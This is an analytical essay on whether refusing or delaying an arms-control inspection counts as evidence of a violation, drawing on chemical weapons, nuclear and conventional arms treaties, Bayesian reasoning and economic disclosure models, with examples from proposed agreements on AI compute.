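# Refusal or delay of a requested inspection as evidence of violation

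## What it means to refuse an inspection

In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit a factory, laboratory, military base or other place to check that its owner is keeping an agreement. Nuclear, chemical and conventional arms treaties rely on these visits, and proposals for agreements on advanced AI include them too. Some states turn inspectors away, while others stall for days or open most buildings but keep one locked. The other parties then have to decide what the refusal means and how to respond.

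A refused inspection is hard to judge because the inspected state controls the evidence. If other states may act only on proof of a violation, a cheater does best by refusing, since an inspection would reveal the proof. If they treat every refusal as proof of guilt, they punish states that have lawful secrets. They also make it easy for a hostile government to discredit a rival by asking to see something the rival will never show and then denouncing the refusal.

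*Technology and politics*, a chapter on verification that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in the 1980s, argues that no international body will ever have the power to force an inspection on a state, and that no state will agree to one that it expects to expose a violation, so the real signal of cheating has to be the refusal. The chapter quotes an American insider who recalled that US planners had reasoned this way: they expected a cheating state to refuse, meant to treat the refusal as the breach, and thought of inspection more as a "trigger mechanism" than as a way of learning anything. Yet in the SALT I talks on strategic arms, American negotiators offered the Soviet Union inspections on request, with the understanding that refusing one would not violate the agreement. The Soviets still objected, because they worried about the political consequences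 of refusing. The two American positions contradict each other, and SIPRI found the trigger theory the more believable account of US thinking.

### Inspections outside the routine

Most inspections follow an agreed schedule or quota, and few of them cause trouble. Disputes mostly concern challenge inspections, which another party or the treaty's governing body demands at short notice at a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member may demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry, and it has no right to refuse. The Executive Council, a board of member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, within 12 hours, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.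 Afterwards the inspectors report what they found and how much access they got. The Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties*, a 2007 report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states that no member had yet tried to use the procedure, although several had voiced suspicions.

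The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. It has a near equivalent called a special inspection, which it requests in addition to routine visits when it has too little information to verify compliance.

Managed access, the usual compromise between inspection and secrecy, is an inspection under agreed limits that protect things unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets a state clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. The state may also have inspectors pick a sample of buildings at random instead of touring them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion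 by other means, and it may not invoke national security to hide a violation.

### Three uses of one refusal

An agreement that provides for inspections imposes two kinds of obligation. The access duty requires a state to let inspectors in, and a state can break it whether or not anything forbidden is on the site. The other is to obey the ban that inspectors check. Breaking that ban, for example by diverting plutonium or conducting an undeclared AI training run, is the underlying violation. A non-compliance finding is a treaty body's formal decision that a party has broken either kind of obligation. The term causes much confusion because newspaper readers who learn that a country is "in non-compliance" cannot tell whether it refused an inspection or has a bomb programme.

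Governments and treaty bodies may treat a refusal as a breach of the duty to allow access, as evidence of the underlying violation, or as a reason they can no longer certify that the state complies. These approaches can lead to very different results.

Physical inspection is a major part of plans for AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that it can often substitute for technical verification methods that do not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) pairs inspections of suspect sites with satellite and infrared images to find hidden data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site once the governing council calls for a challenge inspection.

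Suppose an agreement with a 24-hour rule forbids training runs above a certain size and requires members to declare every large cluster of AI chips. Infrared images show an undeclared, windowless building that gives off as much heat as a big data centre. The council requests an inspection. Guards turn the team away, and the government says the building belongs to its codebreakers.

Once the 24 hours are up, the council can find that the state has breached its access duty. It must show that the request was valid, that the state received it and that no inspectors got in. The finding does not depend on what the building contains.

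Finding that the state is carrying out a forbidden training run is much harder. The council has to weigh the refusal together with the heat, any records of chip purchases and its other evidence. But a codebreaking centre would give off the same heat and would also refuse inspection. How much the refusal should change the council's view depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a refusal is from a violator than from a compliant party. If states with secret but lawful computers nearly always refuse, the ratio is close to one and the refusal is nearly worthless as evidence. On these facts, the council might reasonably make no finding about training.

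After the refusal, the inspectorate could still decline to certify the state's declaration. Last year it told members that, as far as anyone could tell, the state had declared all its large clusters. This year it cannot repeat that. It does not accuse the state of hiding anything in the building, but the other members have lost an assurance they were counting on, and some may start taking precautions in case the state is violating the agreement.

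If the government relents a year later and the inspectors find codebreaking machines, the refusal still breached the access duty, but an accusation of illegal training would have been false. The council can start certifying again if it is satisfied that nobody swapped the machines in the meantime.

American officials have made the same three judgements separately in practice. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 until it expired in February 2026. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, and in 2023 it also stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, the State Department formally found Russia non-compliant on inspections and declined to certify it as compliant with the treaty. The department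 did not find that Russia had violated the warhead limit. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, but thought Russia may have gone over the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year.

The State Department had been more confident of Russia's compliance two years earlier. It then thought that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022, the Arms Control Association reported in 2023, though Russia's last declared figure was 1,549, one warhead below the cap. The public reports don't point to any new evidence of extra warheads. The judgement changed because the last good data got older, which matters when the margin is one warhead. Inspections would have let the Americans count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year, though the State Department conceded that this would not have removed all doubt.

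A breach of the access duty is not always the lesser charge. GCSP's experts noted that a record of apparently small offences, such as refusing access to an inspector, can add up to a material breach. A material breach is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object and purpose, and it entitles other parties to suspend the treaty towards the offender or end it.

### From suspicion to penalty

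Lawyers use two terms to describe how much weight a refusal may carry. The burden of proof determines who must establish a fact, and therefore who loses if nobody can. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. Criminal courts in the English-speaking world require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and civil courts require that a fact be more likely than not. Treaty bodies choose their own wording. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical weapons treaty. They reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

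Under the weakest rule, the accusers must still prove their case to the usual standard, and a refusal only gives them a reason to investigate further. A slightly stronger rule leaves the burden of proof on the accusers but lowers the standard, on the theory that it is unfair to ask them for documents that the accused is withholding.

An adverse inference goes further by treating the refusal itself as evidence. It is a conclusion drawn against a party because that party withheld evidence it controlled. In the data-centre case, the council would reason that if the building's use were innocent, the state could have shown some of it, under shrouds if necessary, and that its failure to do so makes an innocent explanation less credible. The council may decline to draw the inference, and the accusers still bear the burden of proof.

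A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as established unless the party concerned disproves it, so the council would regard the building as an undeclared AI cluster until the state showed otherwise. Whether that is fair depends largely on what the council presumes. A government can show what is in one building, but it cannot show that it has no hidden cluster anywhere in the country, because, as the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* explains, inspections can prove that something existed but can never prove that something is absent. Hans Blix, who led UN inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war, complained that Washington had ignored the related point that an item does not necessarily exist just because nobody can account for it.

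The strongest response to a refusal is an automatic penalty, which takes effect once the refusal is established, without a further political vote. This is the harshest rule for the state, and also the one that requires the fewest assumptions about what happened in the building. Nobody has to conclude that a training run took place, because the penalty is only for breaching the duty to give access. The rule's attraction is that it bypasses boards of governments, where alliances and other quarrels can block action against a guilty party. Such boards made the decisions under the arms control treaties that GCSP's experts surveyed, none of which gave a party the right to take an accused state before an independent court for a binding judgment. Jozef Goldblat, a disarmament scholar writing in the same volume, concluded that if states want to enforce a treaty together without a fresh decision each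 time, they have to agree on the measures in advance.

### Innocent reasons for refusing

Every rule on that scale will sometimes count against a state that refuses an inspection but is hiding nothing forbidden, so it matters how many such states there are likely to be.

The first innocent reason to refuse an inspection is to protect military secrets. SIPRI described how an inspection under a nuclear test ban might keep about 20 people on the ground for roughly six weeks, with helicopters searching a wide area for signs that a small tremor had been an explosion. Most suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union would have occurred in Central Asia, where earthquakes are common and the country had some of its most sensitive military sites. The Soviet government would therefore have had good reason to refuse such an inspection even if it had not tested a weapon.

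Companies may resist inspections to protect trade secrets. Biotechnology firms feared that inspectors would pass their methods to competitors, and their resistance was one of the obstacles to an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks on that system failed in 2001. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limited visits in which inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment and see little else.

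A state may also refuse an inspection because it fears for its leaders' safety. A search of a presidential compound can reveal to an enemy where the president sleeps, and seized files may contain defence plans or personal information. The Arms Control Association's paper raises the possibility that such fears led to some of Iraq's more outrageous obstruction in the 1990s.

A state may also refuse on grounds of sovereignty, even if it has no secret to protect. When governments discussed inspections to enforce the naval treaties of the 1920s, US Secretary of State Frank Kellogg declared that the United States would not tolerate supervision by any outside body. Domestic law can also obstruct an inspection, and the chemical weapons treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches and seizures.

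Danger at a site is sometimes a good reason to refuse or delay an inspection and sometimes a pretext. The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and neither took the pause as a sign of cheating. In August 2022 Russia invoked a clause that temporarily exempts facilities from inspection. The State Department replied that Russia had named no specific conditions at any specific facility. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* recounts that the department also accused Russia of misusing the clause.

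Finally, the state may believe that the inspectors are spies. The American diplomat Averell Harriman recalled the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev comparing him to a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Blix took the worry seriously and promised to throw out any staff he found working for "other agencies". The state may also suspect that the accuser has no real doubts and only wants to harass or embarrass it.

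Russia's conduct over New START fits none of these neatly. Russia first complained about unequal access for its own inspectors, and its foreign minister later linked the cancellation of a meeting on the dispute to the war in Ukraine. That looks like bargaining, which is hardly innocent but is poor evidence of hidden warheads. Managed access, such as shrouding missiles during an inspection, would not have helped, because the dispute was not about protecting secrets.

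## How much a refusal reveals

A refusal cannot prove guilt by itself, because innocent states also have many reasons to refuse an inspection, but it can change the probability that a violation occurred. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, calculates this change from three numbers: how likely a violation was before the request, how often violators refuse, and how often compliant states refuse.

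### The arithmetic

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suspected parties, 100 (10%) are violating an agreement. Violators refuse inspection 80% of the time and compliant parties 20% of the time. If inspectors ask to visit all of them, 80 violators and 180 compliant parties refuse. Violators therefore make up 80 of the 260 refusers, or about 31%. A refusal roughly triples the probability of a violation, but a party that refuses is still more than twice as likely to be compliant as to be in violation.

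The other 20 violators and 720 compliant parties let the inspectors in. About 3% of these 740 parties are violators, so agreeing to an inspection is evidence of compliance even before the inspectors look at anything.

In symbols, let p be the probability of a violation before the request (the prior), v the share of violators who refuse and c the share of compliant parties who refuse. Then:

probability of violation after a refusal = pv / (pv + (1 − p)c)

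The rule is easier to use with odds: multiply the odds before the refusal by v/c to get the odds after it. The fraction v/c is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 80/20, or 4, and it turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 4 to 9. With the prior held at 10%, other refusal rates give these results:

| Violators who refuse | Compliant parties who refuse | Likelihood ratio | Probability of violation after refusal | Probability of violation after admission |
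|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 36% | 0% |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 82% | 2% |

How much a refusal reveals depends mostly on how often compliant parties refuse. SIPRI's argument that no state will accept an inspection it expects to expose a violation concerns only how often violators refuse. Even if the argument is right and every violator refuses, a refusal raises the probability of violation to only 36% if a fifth of compliant parties also refuse. If only 2% of compliant parties refuse, the probability rises to 82%, even if some violators accept inspection.

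Suppose a treaty body wants to be 90% sure before it finds a violation. If the odds of a violation start at 1 to 9, a refusal has to raise them to 9 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81. Even if violators always refused, compliant parties could refuse no more than about 1.2% of the time. That is a low rate for states with military and intelligence secrets to protect. If other evidence had already made a violation as likely as not, a ratio of 9 would be enough.

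Nobody has measured these rates, because challenge inspections are too rare and outsiders often never learn whether a party that refused was guilty. Estimates have to come from reasoning about who gains by refusing, a question economists have studied closely, mostly for salesmen and company managers.

### Why silence can amount to a confession

The best argument for treating refusal as guilt comes from a paper about consumer goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see from the box's size that it holds at most 100, and they know the seller has counted the apples. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can check his statement afterwards at no cost.

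Suppose buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds 50 apples, the average. A seller with 100 apples loses money by leaving his box unlabelled, so he prints the number on it. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has the same reason to label his, then a seller with 98, and so on down. Only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, so buyers treat every unlabelled box as empty. A vague label doesn't hide the number either. If a seller prints "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven".

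Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman showed that it occurs even when the seller has no competitors or repeat customers, and so has the most to gain from misleading people.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and earns a commission on sales. He may withhold any of it but cannot falsify it. In equilibrium, meaning when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

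Applied to inspections, this is a rigorous version of asking what a state has to hide. A state with no violations lets the inspectors in. A state with a few undeclared chips because of a clerical error also lets them in, because it would rather reveal the error than be suspected of a secret training run. Eventually only the worst offenders refuse. Compliant states then never refuse, so a single refusal proves a violation, whatever the prior probability of one was.

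The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Disclosure has to be free and verifiable, the buyer has to know that the seller has the information, and every seller has to want the buyer to think as highly as possible of what is in the box. Milgrom also conceded that the buyer must be able to detect when the seller is holding something back. Any of these assumptions can fail between rival states.

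### When disclosure is costly or impossible

Suppose that labelling a box costs the seller as much as ten apples are worth. If everyone with fewer than 20 apples stays silent, unlabelled boxes hold about ten on average and sell for the price of ten. A seller with 15 apples would net the price of only five by labelling, so he stays silent. A seller with exactly 20 nets the same either way, so the unraveling stops there. If labelling costs as much as 20 apples, the unraveling stops at 40, and sellers with nearly 40 apples stay silent along with those whose boxes are empty.

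The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia built a model of this kind in 1983 to describe how managers decide whether to release information about their company. In the model, managers publish news above a threshold and withhold the rest. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) attributes this result to the cost of disclosing. A higher cost raises the threshold, so managers withhold more good news.

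Accepting an inspection means exposing secrets. A state that has complied perfectly will still refuse if keeping those secrets is worth more to it than being cleared of suspicion. The 20% refusal rate in the opening example could be the share of compliant parties that value their secrets that highly.

Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is free. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when disclosing it would not hurt the company's earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and seem to have no forecast.

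In the apple example, suppose that half of all sellers never counted and cannot prove it, and that every number from none to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who did count then disclose their number only if they have more than about 41 apples. The rest stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from sellers who never counted. If only one seller in ten never counted, silence is less easily explained by ignorance, and the cut-off falls to about 24.

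A government with nothing to hide may still be unable to grant an inspection. A federal government may lack the legal power to open a private company's building to inspectors, or a foreign ministry may have no authority over an army site. If outsiders find this plausible, a violator can claim the same difficulty.

### States that fear what inspectors will learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, include the danger of exposure in a model of two rival states. One may arm in secret, at some expense and with some chance of success in each period. The other may respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. The first state also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also help the other state win a later conflict, for example by showing it what to bomb. Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitoring itself is free,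 and that it sometimes misses arming but never raises a false alarm.

If monitoring gave the watcher no military advantage, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the monitoring were imperfect. When monitoring does give an advantage, an agreement that relies on inspections must meet two conditions. The chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, and the access must reveal little enough that the watcher would rather keep the agreement than attack with what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and no agreement is possible unless the watcher can see enough without inspections, using satellites or spies.

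This theory shows that a state can have a decisive reason to keep inspectors out that would be just as strong if it had nothing forbidden to hide. It does not suggest that states which stay closed are innocent, because in the model a state without an agreement keeps trying to arm. The theory is about why rivals fail to sign agreements, so applying it to a party that has already signed one requires some care.

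Coe and Vaynman give the example of Britain, which resisted inspections in the early 1930s because it had too few weapons. In 1932 the Admiralty advised against inspections under a general disarmament treaty because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had run dangerously low. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France saw the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

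In the early 1980s, during talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors might see in US factories, including stealth technology, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The Soviet refusal was therefore very weak evidence of a plan to cheat, since the United States would have refused too.

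The danger an inspection poses to the inspected country depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on making that material into weapons, which might take them into many military bases. They also compare a country with a free press and privately owned facilities with one whose army runs the relevant sites and whose government conceals most of its affairs. Inspections threaten the secretive country more, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than the same refusal by an open country, although it may look more sinister. Suspicion of the secretive country may still be reasonable, but it should rest on how likely a violation seemed before the refusal.

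### States that profit from doubt

Coe and Vaynman's inspected state would prove its innocence if it could do so safely, but for some states, proving innocence is itself dangerous. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. It assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that inspections cost almost nothing, which removes the obstacles that stopped the apple sellers.

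The small power's leader is either normal or what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning that he might share his weapons with terrorists. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks the small power, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who attacks if he learns that the small power is unarmed but holds back if he thinks it is armed and its leader is normal. Inspectors can find out whether the small power has weapons, but not which kind of leader controls them.

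In the model, an unarmed small power has good reason to refuse inspection, because opportunists would attack if they knew it was unarmed. An armed one may refuse too, because the big power may see its weapons, conclude that its leader is crazy, and attack to disarm him. One equilibrium is therefore full ambiguity, in which the small power refuses whether or not it is armed. The likelihood ratio in that equilibrium is exactly one, so a refusal is no evidence of whether the small power has weapons.

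The same assumptions also permit an equilibrium in which the small power admits inspectors only if it has weapons, because the weapons will deter the opportunists. A refusal then shows that it is unarmed, the opposite of what Grossman's apple seller example would suggest.

In a third equilibrium, the big power begins with either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. After a tough message, the small power lets inspectors in if it is armed and refuses if it is not, so a refusal shows that it is unarmed. After a conciliatory message, it never lets them in, so a refusal reveals nothing about whether it is armed.

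Ambiguity can also weaken the incentive to arm, which complicates any policy of punishing it. In the range of costs that Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, a small power always tries to arm if it expects its arsenal to be exposed. If the small power can keep others guessing, a normal leader may not try to arm, because their doubt already protects him.

The model leaves out any penalty for breaking a treaty. A state that had promised not to build weapons would prove its own violation by showing them to inspectors, so the equilibrium in which only armed states admit inspectors fits states outside a treaty better than states inside one. Full ambiguity applies more easily to states inside a treaty, because a state that has disarmed as promised may still prefer to leave a dangerous neighbour uncertain. It is hard to establish whether any particular government reasons this way. Baliga and Sjöström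 cite Saddam Hussein as a leader who did, while Coe and Vaynman reject that account of Iraq.

### Violators who let the inspectors in

Admitting inspectors is evidence of compliance only if violators refuse more often than compliant parties do. But a violator that is confident inspectors will find nothing has no reason to refuse, and admitting them improves its reputation. It may have moved the equipment, buried it or put it somewhere nobody has thought to look.

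In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected parties, most of the 100 violators might have hidden the evidence so well that only 10 of them refuse inspection. As before, 180 compliant parties refuse in order to protect their secrets. Violators are then 10 of the 190 parties that refuse, about 5%, and 90 of the 810 that accept, about 11%. The likelihood ratio is one half, so refusal is now a mild sign of innocence.

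The search should correct for some of this, since inspectors may find what the violator thought it had hidden. But the violators who agree to a search are mostly the ones with the best hiding places, so a clean result is weaker evidence of compliance than the inspectors' average success rate would suggest. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, while UN inspectors were working in the country. Coe and Vaynman recount that the concealed work came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

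Inspectors learn less when the inspected state chooses what to show them. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer then has to assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item mentioned. Inspectors who tour only buildings selected by their host should likewise assume that the other buildings are no better than the worst one they saw. Random selection, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, avoids this problem.

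### What makes a refusal more telling

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when compliant parties have fewer reasons to refuse. Inspectors can reduce those reasons by the way they ask, most usefully by offering managed access. If shrouds and restricted rooms protect a site's secrets, a compliant party loses its main reason to refuse.

The missile talks of the 1980s moved in this direction. American negotiators replaced "anytime, anywhere" inspections with a plan to closely monitor a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go undetected. Rejecting that plan would have revealed much more about Soviet intentions than rejecting the original one.

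The protection has to convince the state being inspected, however confident the inspectors are in it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to the monitoring of AI chips. He worries about what a rival could infer from harmless-looking records, now or with better analysis later. He wants the inspected party to be able to check exactly what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, but considers it an open question whether this can work against a hostile state. Until it does, some compliant parties will keep refusing even managed access.

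A party that rejects one form of access can propose another. Grossman similarly found that sellers who cannot prove the quality of their goods can still offer a full warranty, and that buyers assume the worst of a seller who offers less. A state that keeps inspectors out of a room but lets them take samples from the drains is behaving like a party with a secret to protect. If it turns down every alternative and suggests none, protecting a secret becomes a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

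A refusal also reveals more when the request is specific. Almost any government would refuse to open every building on a naval base, but far fewer innocent governments would refuse to let two inspectors spend an afternoon measuring the power supply to one hall, because the inspectors could learn little else from the visit. Violators are also more likely to refuse a well-aimed request, which further raises the ratio of their refusal rate to that of innocent governments.

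Independent evidence can raise the prior probability of a violation. If satellite images and purchase records have already brought the probability to 50%, a refusal with a likelihood ratio of only 4 raises it to 80%. Independent evidence can also raise the likelihood ratio by ruling out innocent explanations. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, showed that the more likely investors are to find out whether a company has received information, the worse the news has to be before the company withholds it. Similarly, shipping records that show thousands of AI chips entering a building make it hard for the owner to claim there is nothing to inspect. If infrared images prompted the request and have already raised the prior, using them to raise the likelihood ratio as well would count them twice, unless they also rule out an innocent explanation.

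Repeated refusals are seldom independent, so later ones usually add less evidence than the first. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, two would raise a 10% prior to 64% and three would raise it to 88%. But a government that turns inspectors away from its codebreaking centre in March will do the same in June for the same reason, so the June refusal adds almost nothing. Several refusals are stronger evidence when no single innocent explanation covers them all, or when a state opens its most sensitive bases but keeps one ordinary warehouse shut.

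A pattern of refusals can also suggest an innocent motive. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's personal security. But the security office that guarded him had also been responsible for hiding weapons, so the obstruction could have been meant to protect him or to conceal weapons.

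## When delay or partial access counts as refusal

In practice, a government can delay an inspection without ever saying no, which falls between the two cases considered so far, admitting inspectors and turning them away. It can welcome the inspection, query the map, wait for a minister to return from abroad and open the gates a week later. If only an outright no counts as refusal, a violator can delay inspectors this way without being counted as refusing.

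The week matters because a violator can use it to clean the site. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 suspected parties are violators, but this time all 1,000 admit inspectors, who never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors arrive promptly, they find evidence at 90 of the 100 guilty sites. That leaves 10 violators among the 910 parties with a clean result, or about 1%. If a week's delay lets violators remove enough evidence that inspectors catch only 30, then 70 of the 970 parties with a clean result are violators, or about 7%. The probability of a violation was 10% before the inspection, so a clean result after a week's delay is weak evidence of compliance. The Arms Control Association likewise says that some inspections are held at short notice to leave less chance to hide illegal activity.

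An agreement can't count every delay as a refusal, because compliant parties also need time to cover sensitive equipment, find whoever has the keys and verify the inspectors' identities. If the rules allow five days, many compliant states will use most of them, so a delay of that length is almost no evidence of a violation. Drafters need to set a limit that is long enough for honest preparation but too short for a violator to clean up the site, and to specify who can declare that the limit has passed. Existing treaties set the limit much better than they specify who makes that declaration.

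### No right to refuse: the Chemical Weapons Convention

A challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the inspected state may not refuse, is to take place "anywhere without delay". The convention's annex on verification shows how long "without delay" can last. Its main deadlines count from the moment the inspection team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport:

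| Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | Latest time for each step at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the inspectors asked for, or proposes another |
| 36 | The state has brought the team to the boundary, and inspectors start watching the exits |
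| 108 | The inspectors have access inside |

A state that gets the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed can therefore keep inspectors outside for 120 hours, or five days. Most of that time is for negotiating the boundary, which the treaty calls the perimeter. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the state's version becomes final. The state's perimeter must enclose the whole of the requested one, and the state must still give access inside the requested perimeter by hour 108, so it can delay the inspection but cannot exclude a suspicious building from it. The process is faster at sites the state has already declared. The team must reach the perimeter of those sites within 24 hours, and at most of them the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours.

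Monitoring under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex partly makes up for delayed access. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles under managed access and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search personal passenger cars or people leaving the site, so someone could still carry out a hard drive, but a truckload of reactor vessels would be hard to hide. The bigger gap is before the inspectors reach the perimeter. The state has 12 hours' notice and another 12 hours after the team lands before anyone has to record what leaves. For up to 24 hours after that, the state may do the recording itself.

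Partial access is harder to judge than lateness. Inspectors may be inside the perimeter by hour 108 but find a room they want to see locked. That is not automatically a breach, because the annex leaves the extent of access to negotiation. The state must still try to resolve the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. But the inspection may last only 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it, so long negotiations over access leave less time to inspect.

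The convention gives no one the specific job of declaring a deadline missed, so the matter must wait until the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report. The inspectors must produce a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection. After its review, the Council can recommend measures to the full membership. A state that kept inspectors out would have broken its duty to give access, but the convention does not define refusal, set the point at which delay becomes refusal, or treat either as evidence of chemical weapons. The only refusal Article IX mentions is that of an observer, whom the accusing state may send with the inspectors. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

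It is unknown how the Council would treat a state that gave inspectors access at hour 109. The procedure was still unused in mid-2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When members suspected the use of chemical weapons, they asked for improvised missions instead, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. One reason may be that the procedure's reputation makes governments hesitate to use it over a mere doubt. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, written while he was a technical adviser to the British negotiators, recalled that the original idea was a rather dramatic measure of last resort with a high political profile.

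A state can also stall before most of the deadlines start to run. All the deadlines after the initial notice depend on the team's arrival at a point of entry. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated one, although the convention requires it, and 20 had given inspectors no usable information about visas. A state that leaves a team waiting at a consulate neglects other duties, but none of its 108 hours has passed. Under the inspection protocol of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, a state must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or as soon as the team lands. Once it knows that an inspection is coming, it may not object to any inspector named for the visit. According to the US government's analysis of the protocol, this ban is meant to stop a state from using objections to delay or prevent the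 inspection.

### A right to refuse, with something owed in return

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons that states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It lasted until 2023, when Russia left and the NATO members suspended it. States had to accept a quota of inspections at their declared bases. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could also ask to search a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres anywhere else. Its section on *Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas* expressly allowed the inspected state to refuse.

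The state had two hours to answer. If it agreed, it had to get the inspectors to the area within nine hours, or 15 in mountains or other difficult terrain. Inspectors could therefore reach ordinary terrain within 11 hours of requesting access. Escorts could then delay their access to parts of the area, but if the delay exceeded four hours, the team could cancel the inspection without a committee's permission. The lost hours did not count against the inspectors' allotted time, so delay did not shorten the search, although it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cancelling was not a finding against the host, and the section did not call the delay a violation.

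A state that refused an inspection had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area held none of the weapons the treaty limited. If such weapons were there but belonged to internal security forces, the state had to let inspectors see them. A refused request did not count against the inspection quota, and the inspectors could immediately name another area or a declared base. The assurance was the weak point, because the section set no deadline for giving it and named nobody to decide whether it was good enough.

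A lawful refusal is poor evidence of cheating because compliant states are also free to refuse. But a state that may refuse has little reason to agree and then stall. Under the CFE Treaty, inspectors knew after two hours whether they would be admitted and, if refused, could try somewhere else the same day. A state trying to obstruct a chemical weapons inspection could keep inspectors uncertain about access for most of a week.

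Britain had proposed a stricter bargain four years earlier, during negotiations on the chemical weapons ban. The United States had put forward a very demanding inspection scheme in 1984, and the Soviet Union had refused to negotiate on it. In July 1986 the British minister Timothy Renton presented a compromise, paper CD/715. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament's debates, he said a challenged state would have ten days to demonstrate its compliance, normally by admitting an international team. In exceptional circumstances it could refuse direct inspection, provided it could demonstrate compliance by other means.

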